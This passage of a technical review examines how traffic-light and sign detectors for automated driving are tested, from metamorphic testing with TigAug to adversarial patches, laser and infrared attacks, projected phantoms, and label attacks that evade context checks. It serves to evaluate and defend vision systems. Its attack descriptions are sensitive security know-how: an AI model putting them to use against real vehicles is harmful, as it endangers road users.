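COCO-O does not show which lost cue made a detector fail. A sketch has no colour or texture and often little background. Zlotnikov and colleagues point out that a benchmark that varies several factors at once can't isolate the role of context. The bad-weather group consists of different photographs, with different scenes and objects partly covered by snow, although Mao and colleagues regard it as a pure change of appearance.

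*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) describes COCO-DC, a dataset that comes closer to separating the cues. It has 1,127 photographs in which the objects stand out from their backgrounds, and one of its four subsets changes only the background colours. If a detector finds a stop sign in the original photograph but misses it in the recoloured one, colour outside the sign must have mattered. However, the subset recolours the whole background rather than adding one red object near a real signal.

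The simplest way to test a traffic light detector in an unfamiliar place is to train it on one dataset and test it on another. One such test trained on DriveU and tested on ATLAS, but the cameras and classes also differed. A cleaner comparison would use the same camera in both places and count only the classes that both datasets share. Suitable images of rare situations are hard to find. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Techniques for Traffic Visual Elements*, which covers nearly 40 datasets, lists limited data on rare scenes as one of the remaining problems.

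### Metamorphic testing

A tester who alters an image needs to know what the detector should output for the new version. Asking people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether two outputs are related in the right way. For example, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so a tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still run a program on 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the results differ, the program has a fault.

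Adding light rain to an image should leave a traffic light detector's output unchanged, and turning a red light green should change only the state in the output. A detector that misses a light in both the dry and the rainy image still passes the rain test, so metamorphic testing can find only mistakes that make the outputs inconsistent.

Researchers have used metamorphic testing on several parts of driving systems. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023) reports that brightening one region of a scene made Apollo identify obstacles inconsistently. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, check sequences of relations across several inputs and outputs, which may reveal failures that a single change would not.

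### The two relations and twelve changes in TigAug

*TigAug* applies metamorphic testing to traffic lights. If i is an image, t a change to it and m the detector's output, its two relations are:

m(t(i)) = m(i) for changes to the weather or the camera

m(t(i)) = t(m(i)) for changes to the traffic lights

In the second relation, the tool makes the same change to the output as to the image. If it moves a light 20 pixels to the right, the detector's box should also move 20 pixels to the right.

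The tool compares mAP50-95 on the original and altered test sets, with the labels adjusted to match each change. It does not require exact equality, because a box that shifted by one pixel would then count as a failure. The published results are therefore drops in average accuracy, not counts of broken relations.

The test used four detector designs (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD), each trained once on LISA and once on BSTLD. Removing duplicates and monochrome images left 36,265 images in LISA and 10,300 in BSTLD. Across the eight detectors and all twelve changes, mAP fell by 39.8% on average.

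| Family | Changes | Average fall in mAP | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | 42.6% | Fog, 50.3% |
| Camera | Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | 41.8% | Motion blur, 63.5% |
| Traffic lights | Colour, position, added lights, rotation, scaling | 36.5% | Rotation, 63.9% |

The overall average gives every detector equal weight, including some that hardly worked in the first place. SSD on BSTLD fell from 0.057 to 0.037, a loss of 35%. YOLOv5 on LISA, a more useful detector, fell from 0.615 to 0.422.

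The five changes to the lights work as follows:

- Rotation turns upright housings horizontal and horizontal ones upright, keeping red at the top or on the left. It reduced mAP by 63.9%, probably because the detectors had trained on few horizontal lights.
- Scaling imitates a greater distance. The tool adds invented scenery around the image and shrinks the result to the original size, which leaves the lights in a 1,280-pixel-wide image at 80% of their former width. This caused the smallest fall of all twelve changes, 17.1%.
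- The colour change turns red lights green and green lights red, and leaves yellow ones alone.
- The position change moves some of the lights sideways by the width of their own box.
- Adding lights means copying existing ones and pasting them nearby.

The average for the family implies that the last three changes reduced mAP by about 34% on average. A drop near that size would be large for the position change, which keeps the light on its pole and leaves its surroundings almost the same. Traces of editing may partly explain it.

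### Retraining and unnatural images

For each change, the team then added a fifth of the altered training images to the original training set and retrained the detectors. Their mAP on altered test images rose by 67.5% on average, while their scores on unaltered images stayed about the same. The gain is a larger percentage than the original loss only because it is measured from a lower score; a score that has fallen by 39.8% has to rise by 66% to recover. When the team trained YOLOv5 on all twelve changes together, the detector scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, close to the original detector's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

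This recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the same program altered both the training and the test images. Michaelis and colleagues do not allow such training for COCO-C, which is meant to measure how detectors handle corruptions they have not trained on. They also cite experiments in which training on one kind of distortion did not help with others. Training on eleven of the changes and testing on the twelfth would show whether the retrained detectors had learned anything more general.

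LISA's frames come from continuous video, which could also have raised the scores. If the team put neighbouring frames into both the training and test sets, the detectors were tested on images nearly identical to ones they had trained on, showing the same junctions and queues.

Three graduate students checked the altered LISA images and judged an average of 27.9% per change to be unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure, blur and scaling, but between 32% and 56% for the other seven changes. Some snow and fog images hid the lights so well that people could not recognise them either. The first relation is wrong for those images, because a detector should not keep reporting a light that nobody can make out. Part of the 50.3% fall in fog therefore does not reflect detector errors.

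When the tool recoloured, moved, copied or rotated a light, the usual problem was that the label box was larger than the light, so the cut-out included a strip of the old background. *TigAug* concludes that the images need no cleaning. That is reasonable for training, where the unnatural images did no harm, but less so for measurement, because the original detectors lost less accuracy when the team removed the unnatural images from the test.

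### Lamp colour, lamp position and lookalikes

An earlier test by Bai and colleagues (2021) changed only the colour of traffic lights. According to *TigAug*, they marked the lamp by hand and filled it with one colour, such as pure red (RGB 255, 0, 0). Real lamps in photographs rarely look this uniform because of clipping and glare. TigAug shifts the hue instead, which preserves the variation within the lamp.

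It also flips the housing upside down, so that a light changed from green to red has its lit lamp at the top, as regulations require. This makes the image more realistic but prevents the test from separating colour from position. A detector that relies on hue and one that relies on position would both output "red" here and pass.

Recolouring the lamp without moving it would distinguish these detectors, but the altered image has no agreed correct answer, since a red lamp at the bottom is not a standard signal. A tester could still use the image with a weaker rule, such as that the detector must not output "green" when either the lamp's colour or its position indicates red.

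The fall in mAP after the colour change doesn't show that detectors confused the colours. In both colour-change examples in an earlier draft of *TigAug*, the detector missed a light altogether. The pasted edges may have caused this, or the detector may have relied on the original colour to find the light.

None of the twelve changes adds a coloured object that is not a signal. The "added lights" are copies of real ones, so a detector is right to report them. Detectors sometimes mistook the rear lamps of cars for traffic lights in images with altered weather or exposure, but the results do not count these errors separately.

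A related tool, MetaOD, could serve as a model for the missing test. *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* describes the tool, which inserts objects into photographs and checks that the detections of everything else stay the same. For traffic lights, a tester could insert a red jacket, a flag or a brake lamp, then check that the real lights are still detected in the same states and that no new light is detected. The second check has to include the inserted object itself, because a false detection is most likely there.

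The table compares the tests by the kind of change they cover.

| Test | Appearance | Context | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital distortion | No | No |
| COCO-O | Weather and artistic styles | Changes too, but not separately | No |
| COCO-DC | No | Background colour, texture and content | No |
| DriveU to ATLAS | New cameras, more rain | New streets | Only those met by chance |
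| *TigAug* | Weather, exposure, blur, lamp colour | Small moves and added lights | No |
| ContextShift | Little, apart from traces of pasting | New backgrounds | No |
| Inserted jackets or flags | No | One additional object | Yes |

### Measures that reveal cue errors

Average precision (AP) can remain high even when important errors, such as misses, increase sharply. In ContextShift, for example, YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP in new scenes, although its misses rose by 159%. Xue and Kim also note that mean average precision (mAP) makes it hard to isolate particular kinds of error.

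False positives per hour are easier to relate to driving. Suppose a detector reports one false light in 10,000 frames and processes 10 frames per second:

10 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 3.6 false positives per hour

If those 10,000 frames contain 20,000 real lights and the detector finds them all, its precision is 99.995%, but a car that braked for every false light would do so about every 17 minutes.

An evaluator should record the number and duration of false detections as well as the number of false frames, because the same hourly rate of false frames can describe very different behaviour. Over ten hours, 3.6 false frames per hour could be 36 separate flickers, which smoothing over nine frames would remove, or one false red light lasting 3.6 seconds, which would get through the smoothing and stop the car.

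Another measure from counterfactual pairs is the share of answers that flip when one factor changes. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 junctions with a green light appear twice, once with a pedestrian in a grey jacket and once with the same jacket in red. The detector reads 950 lights correctly in each version. If it fails on the same 50 junctions both times, no answer flips and the jacket's colour has no effect. If it fails on a different 50 each time, 100 answers flip, although accuracy is still 95% in both versions.

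The direction of the flips also matters. In the second case, 50 answers go wrong when the jacket turns red and 50 become right, which suggests that the detector is unstable but has no particular bias towards red. If 80 answers went wrong and only 10 became right, the red jacket would be the likely cause. A full test needs pairs in which the lamp changes as well as pairs in which the jacket changes, because the answer should always change with the lamp and never with the jacket.

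Sorting errors by type also helps. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes TIDE, a scheme with six error types. These include classification errors, where the detector finds an object but gives it the wrong class, and background errors, where it reports an object but no target object is present. Reading a red light as green is a classification error, while mistaking a jacket, a flag or the moon for a traffic light is a background error. TIDE doesn't record which of these lookalikes caused a background error, so someone has to label them.

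Miller and colleagues divide misses further, into five causes, by examining the detector's internal steps. In one, the detector never proposes a box around the object, and in another, it proposes a box but classifies the contents as background. If the detector misses a temporary light at roadworks, these two failures look the same in the output but need different fixes.

The error rate for a type of lookalike is useful only when combined with how often a car meets it. Suppose a detector mistakes 1 in 1,000 brake lamps and 1 in 20 low yellow moons for traffic lights. If a car passes 2,000 brake lamps an hour and drives towards a low moon once in 50 hours, brake lamps cause two false detections an hour and the moon causes one in 1,000 hours, even though the error rate for the moon is 50 times higher.

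### How many images are enough

A test without any errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 trials, p is about 0.1%. At 10 frames per second, an error in 0.1% of frames means 36 errors an hour. To rule out more than 3.6 an hour, the test would need 30,000 independent frames without an error. The rule also applies to driving time, as in the Karlsruhe test. Showing that false braking happens less than once in 100 hours would take 300 hours of driving without any.

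Successive video frames show almost the same scene, so they are not independent trials. At 10 frames per second, 3,000 frames make up only five minutes of video, which might cover 12 junctions with 250 frames each.

Statisticians estimate how much such a sample is worth with this formula, where m is the number of frames per junction and r is the correlation between errors at the same junction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

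If r is 0.5, the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and a test with no errors only rules out error rates above roughly 12%. If r is 1, they provide as much as 12, one for each junction, and the limit rises to 22%. The formula is only a rough guide for such small numbers, and r cannot be estimated from a test with no errors. It is therefore more cautious to count junctions instead of frames.

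Altered images have the same problem, because applying twelve changes separately to each of LISA's 6,166 test images produces nearly 74,000 pictures but adds no new junctions. For lookalikes, 3,000 independent trials would mean 3,000 encounters with different jackets, flags and brake lamps on different streets. Pasting one red jacket into images of 3,000 junctions would test many settings but only one jacket.

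## Adversarial evaluation

In an adversarial test, someone searches for a change that makes a particular detector fail. Rain, new streets and random edits are natural tests by comparison, because nobody chose them for their effect on that detector. A detector can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Average and worst-case errors

Suppose a tester hangs each of 100 posters, one at a time, under the traffic light at each of 100 junctions, and a detector misreads the light in 100 of the 10,000 combinations. A natural test, which picks combinations at random, gives an error rate of about 1%. An adversarial test uses the most harmful poster at each junction. The worst-case error rate is then 100% if every junction has one poster that causes an error, but 1% if all 100 errors happen at the same junction.

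An attacker may have to use the same poster everywhere. Across 100 junctions, the best single poster works at only one if a different poster is harmful at each junction, or at all 100 if the same poster is harmful everywhere. Researchers call a pattern universal if it works across many scenes.

The worst case depends on what the attacker can do, so a test needs a threat model, which states the attacker's knowledge, access and goal. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and internal values, while a black-box attacker does not. The attacker might be able to alter the camera's image files, hang up a poster or shine a light from the roadside. The goal may be to make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel one, such as by classifying a red light as green.

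*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) includes a table of physical attacks on sign recognition, which classifies most of the sticker and printed-pattern attacks as white-box and the laser and shadow attacks as black-box. Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so a white-box result applies to a commercial car only if the same pattern also works on a network the attacker has never seen.

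### Patches beneath traffic lights

In *Fool the Stoplight*, a team from Karlsruhe tested adversarial patches mounted below traffic lights, like posters on the poles. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, and must use the same pattern for every light. They concentrated on making the detector mislabel lights rather than miss real ones or detect nonexistent ones, because a stored map can expose a hidden light and make an invented one implausible.

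The team first inserted patches digitally into test images from BSTLD, LISA, HDTLR and DriveU. The attack worked on all four datasets, and YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. BSTLD was the easiest to attack, which the team attributes to its small number of classes. On LISA and HDTLR, the patches also hid some lights and made the detectors report lights on the patch itself. A patch meant to make the detectors classify red arrows as green caused errors on arrows that were already green. The team describes these results in words and pictures but gives no success rates, so the differences between datasets are hard to judge.

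The next test used a mobile traffic light of the kind found at roadworks. Before adding any patch, the team tested six BSTLD-trained detectors on photographs of this light. All six did well on green, with an AP of at least 0.97, but their AP for red ranged from 0.23 to almost 1. The unfamiliar light therefore made some detectors unreliable on red even without a patch. The team then attacked the detector with the best scores, so its failures with a patch in view are unlikely to come from the unfamiliar light alone.

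Printed patches often had only half of their intended effect. Some stopped the detector from reporting the red light but did not make it report a green one. A patch that did both in the digital test could do only the first once it was printed and photographed outdoors. The team judged success by looking at the results, and again gives no count.

### What the green regions suggest

A heat map of the most influential pixels showed that an area near the top of one printed patch strongly affected the detector's score for "green". Another patch had no such area, and it suppressed detection of the red light without causing the detector to report a green one. When the team discouraged green in the patches, the green areas shrank and the detector reported fewer nonexistent lights.

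The simplest explanation is that the detector classified the green area as a lit lamp. Missing the red light and falsely detecting a green one would then be separate effects, and only the second would require green pixels.

However, position may have contributed as much as colour. The patch hangs just below the usual place of the green lamp, so a green area at the top of the patch roughly matches the lamp in both colour and position. Shape may matter too, since the patches made for the later road test looked more like traffic lights than the earlier ones did. Because the patches came from a search for anything that would raise the score for "green", their green areas show that green can raise that score, but not how much the detector relies on colour in ordinary traffic.

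The team does not report three printed controls that would help separate these explanations: the same patch in grey, a plain green square, and the original patch hung above the light instead of below.

### Why the full pipeline was harder to mislead

In the last test, a research car drove itself around a closed site in Karlsruhe using the ATLAS framework, with its map, tracking and several cameras. The team made the patches for this test from images of three traffic lights on the same site, which gave the attacker a considerable advantage.

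The framework discarded invented lights and gave hidden ones an unknown state, which it treats as red. Where several lights controlled the car's lane, a patch under one of them had no effect on the decision, because the framework used the unaffected light. Relabelling worked only at junctions with a single light, and only sometimes, under cloud. Under a bright, clear sky, the patches lowered the confidence slightly but never changed the state.

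When the attack worked, the car drove on towards the red light without slowing. Within 7 metres, the framework sometimes recovered the correct state and then lost it, so the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres it always recovered, but by then the car could only stop beyond the stop line. The team describes the errors as reliable at medium distance and inconsistent under cloud, but does not report the number of runs for either.

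Tracking reduces the effect of a weak patch but can make a strong one more effective. Suppose the framework needs five wrong detections out of nine to change the state, and the patch causes errors independently in each frame. A patch that works in 20% of frames changes the state about 2% of the time, one that works in 50% changes it half the time, and one that works in 80% changes it 98% of the time. A patch near the middle of this range would make the state switch back and forth, much as it did below 7 metres.

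The distances in this test were short. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking about 96 metres before the stop line if it brakes gently, and at that distance the light and the patch are each only a few pixels wide in the image. A patch that works only near the junction might therefore take effect too late to stop the car from braking for a light it has already recognised. It would be more dangerous to a car already moving slowly or about to set off.

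The site test also does not show how well the pipeline would withstand an attack designed for it. The team made the patches to mislead the detector, then tried them on the whole system. They did not report a test with a patch under every relevant light, which would have left no unaffected light to protect the car.

### Optical attacks on colour

An attacker can change the colour of a traffic light in the camera image without altering anything in the street. *Rolling Colors* (2022) used a laser aimed at the camera, whose rolling shutter turned the light into a coloured stripe that could cover the traffic light in the image. Across two recognition systems and five cameras, the highest success rate was 86.25% for turning green into red and 30% for the more dangerous change from red to green. The effect lasted over consecutive frames against a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away.

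This attack comes close to the missing test, in which a lamp changes colour but stays in the same place. When the systems read the light as green, the lit lamp was still in the position for red. In those trials the false colour therefore outweighed the lamp's position, unless the stripe also hid which lamp was lit. The failed attempts are harder to interpret, because the lamp's position may have prevented the error, or the stripe may have missed the light or had the wrong colour.

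*Fool the Stoplight* points out that the attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to follow the moving camera and synchronise the laser with it. The slides for *Rolling Colors* propose cameras that expose all rows at once, or cameras that expose them in a random order, which would scatter the stripe across the image.

*Fool the Stoplight* also summarises a 2024 study of attacks that aim a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera, from up to 25 metres away. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time at low speed, but the trial was indoors, and the study tested only how a system classifies a light it has already found. In older lights with incandescent bulbs, reflectors spread the laser light and make it seem to come from the lamp, so the result may not apply to LED signals.

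Infrared light is invisible to people but can affect a camera. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) tests infrared laser reflections on traffic signs against a certified defence, which is supposed to guarantee that no attack of a specified kind could have changed the answer. The defence wrongly certified at least 33.5% of the cases, probably because the reflections did not fit the kind of attack it assumed. A detector based on the physical properties of the reflections caught 96% of the attacks. A developer would also need the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary signs to judge whether it would be useful in a car.

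Attacks with light tend to be unstable on the road. Sun, Huang and Wei (2024) explain in *Embodied Laser Attack* that a laser beam has few properties to vary, so it is hard to find one setting that works from every distance and angle. They instead adjust the laser continuously as the car approaches, which makes the attack more robust but requires more equipment at the roadside.

### Phantoms and a four-part defence

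A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of an object, so it needs no optimised pattern. Nassi and colleagues, who projected signs for the Mobileye camera, describe an earlier study in which a stop sign appeared for a split second in a McDonald's advertisement on a digital billboard, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The smoothing methods described earlier are meant to reject such brief detections, so either the sign stayed visible for enough frames to be accepted or the system required very few.

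In their own threat model, the attacker breaks into a printing company's computer and alters an advertisement before it goes on a bus or billboard, so nobody has to be at the roadside. The harm depends on the car. A warning system displays a false speed limit, while a system that controls the car might brake.

The billboard study also proposes a defence with four small neural networks, each of which checks one aspect of a detected object. One checks whether a sign fits its surroundings. Another examines the surface, where leaves or bricks may show through a projected image. The other two check whether the brightness is plausible and whether the depth is right. A final step combines the four results.

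Separate judgements are useful because different phantoms fail different checks. A sign projected onto leaves has the wrong surface and surroundings, while a sign on a digital billboard may be too bright. The altered lottery advertisement that deceived the Mobileye camera is harder to reject because printed paper is smooth and reflects daylight much as a real sign does, which leaves only context and depth to distinguish it. A real sign is also flat, so depth helps only by comparison with the surroundings. A sign on a post stands in front of the street behind it, but a number on a poster is in the same plane as the rest of the poster.

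The same checks could also reject real signs. A speed limit sign on the back of a roadworks vehicle has unusual surroundings and lies in the same plane as the panel around it, yet it may be in force. If each of four independent checks wrongly rejected 2% of real signs, and one failed check were enough to discard a sign, the system would discard almost 8% of real signs. Requiring several failed checks would reduce this loss, but the system would then accept the lottery advertisement if it failed only one.

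### Attacks that use context

An attacker can leave the target untouched and change only what surrounds it. *Fool the Stoplight* used patches that lie entirely outside the light's box, and they still changed the detector's output for that light. Nearby pixels can therefore affect which state the detector reports, as well as whether it detects a light at all. But a patch optimised for this purpose is a much stronger cue than any ordinary poster, so the result does not mean that posters on traffic light poles are a common cause of errors.

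Context can also serve as a defence. If a detector reports a boat next to a stop sign, the system can flag a possible attack because the two so rarely appear together. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, tested a simple version of this check. It accepts a list of detected objects only if every pair on the list has appeared together in the training photographs.

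To get past the check, they changed several labels together. In their example, an attacker who wants a pedestrian crossing to be detected as a boat also changes the stop sign's label to water, because people, boats and water often appear together. An attack counted as successful only if the target received the intended label and the whole list passed the check. The table gives success rates in per cent on 500 everyday photographs, with the largest image changes the team allowed. The attacker knew the first detector but not the other three.

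| Detector | Random labels | Only the target changed | Labels changed consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (known) | 34.0 | 60.0 | 92.6 |
| RetinaNet | 29.0 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| Libra R-CNN | 30.0 | 29.8 | 61.6 |
| FoveaBox | 25.4 | 34.8 | 56.8 |

The check stopped many careless attacks, but attacks that changed only the target still succeeded 60% of the time on the known detector. The test photographs came from a dataset with only 20 kinds of object, many of which appear together at least sometimes. A stricter check would also reject rare pairs, but it would reject more genuine scenes. With the smallest image changes, the consistent attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on the known detector but only 23% to 28% of the time on the other detectors.

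These attacks altered the whole image file, which an attacker using a poster cannot do. Cai and colleagues also assumed that the attacker and defender use the same list of plausible pairs, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice.

A check based on which objects appear together would not catch a traffic light relabelled from red to green, because both states are equally plausible at a junction. A useful check would have to compare the light's state with other evidence, such as the other lights for the same lane or the movement of crossing traffic. In the site test, the ATLAS framework did something somewhat similar by preferring the most confidently classified light, but it would choose the wrong state if the altered light had the higher confidence.

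### Tests of commercial vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using printed speed limit signs with changes people would hardly notice. Two newer studies suggest very different levels of vulnerability in such systems.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that such systems keep signs in memory once they have recognised them, so an attack that hides a sign only after that point does not remove it from the display.

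*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, published that November, describes another team's attempt to make detectors report signs that weren't there. The team used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or logos to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. One commercial car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and another a false warning of children crossing. Each car passed the picture ten times in each arrangement, and the overall success rate was 97%.

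If a car stores its detections, making it detect a sign that isn't there is easier than hiding a real one. Suppose the camera records 30 frames on the approach, one detection is enough, and the frames are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame hides it for the whole approach 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). An attack with a 10% chance of producing a false sign in each frame succeeds 96% of the time. Real systems may require several detections, and errors in neighbouring frames are related, so the true difference is probably smaller.

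A car's memory can also distort the test, because the car may display a sign stored from the previous run. The team that made up its own signs therefore drove the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear.

Speed also matters, because a car's camera records only about a sixth as many frames over the same distance at 50 km/h as at 8 km/h. A test of whether someone can hide a sign from the car would therefore favour the car if run at very low speed. The test with invented signs was also limited to two vehicles and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon. An observer in the back seat recorded what the displays showed, which does not show that either car would have slowed down.

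The same team tested defences on ordinary detectors. The strongest defence masks suspicious regions of the image. It reduced the attack's success rate to 44% but was unusable, because only 4% of real signs remained detectable. A milder defence preserved 97% of real signs, but 83% of the attacks still worked. A third method compares the detector's output with the meaning of the image. It caught the pictures without text but missed those with text. The team suggests making detectors rely more on a sign's text, as people do. That might help against a disguised logo, but not against a T-shirt with the word STOP on it.

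All these vehicle tests concern signs. There seem to be no published tests of adversarial patches against traffic light recognition in a commercial car.

### From the laboratory to the road

An attack that works on a test image can fail on a moving car for several reasons, the first being that the car may use a different detector. One earlier sign attack worked 98.6% of the time on the network it was designed for, but less than 5% of the time on most others. The newer pictures had an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors, which makes their success on commercial cars less surprising.

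Distance also limits attacks. In a driving simulator, the newer pictures made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. The team attributes the difference mainly to range. In a separate outdoor comparison, one of the earlier attacks fooled a detector only from about 15 metres, while the newer pictures worked from up to 30 metres. Success rates measured on close-up images can therefore greatly overstate the effect on driving.

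A successful attack proves that a failure is possible under the stated conditions. It doesn't show how likely that failure is in normal traffic, because the attacker searched for the image that caused it. It also doesn't show how often deliberate attacks will occur, which depends on how many people try.

A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because another patch, a better search or different weather might still defeat the detector. Repeating the same attack many times without success sets an upper limit on the detector's failure rate against that attack, but not against an attacker who changes methods. A failed attack is most informative about a defence when the attacker knew about the defence and designed the attack to get around it. The consistent labels in the test by Cai and colleagues were designed this way, and they defeated the check. The patches on the Karlsruhe site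 were not, so their limited success may overstate how secure the map and tracking make the car.
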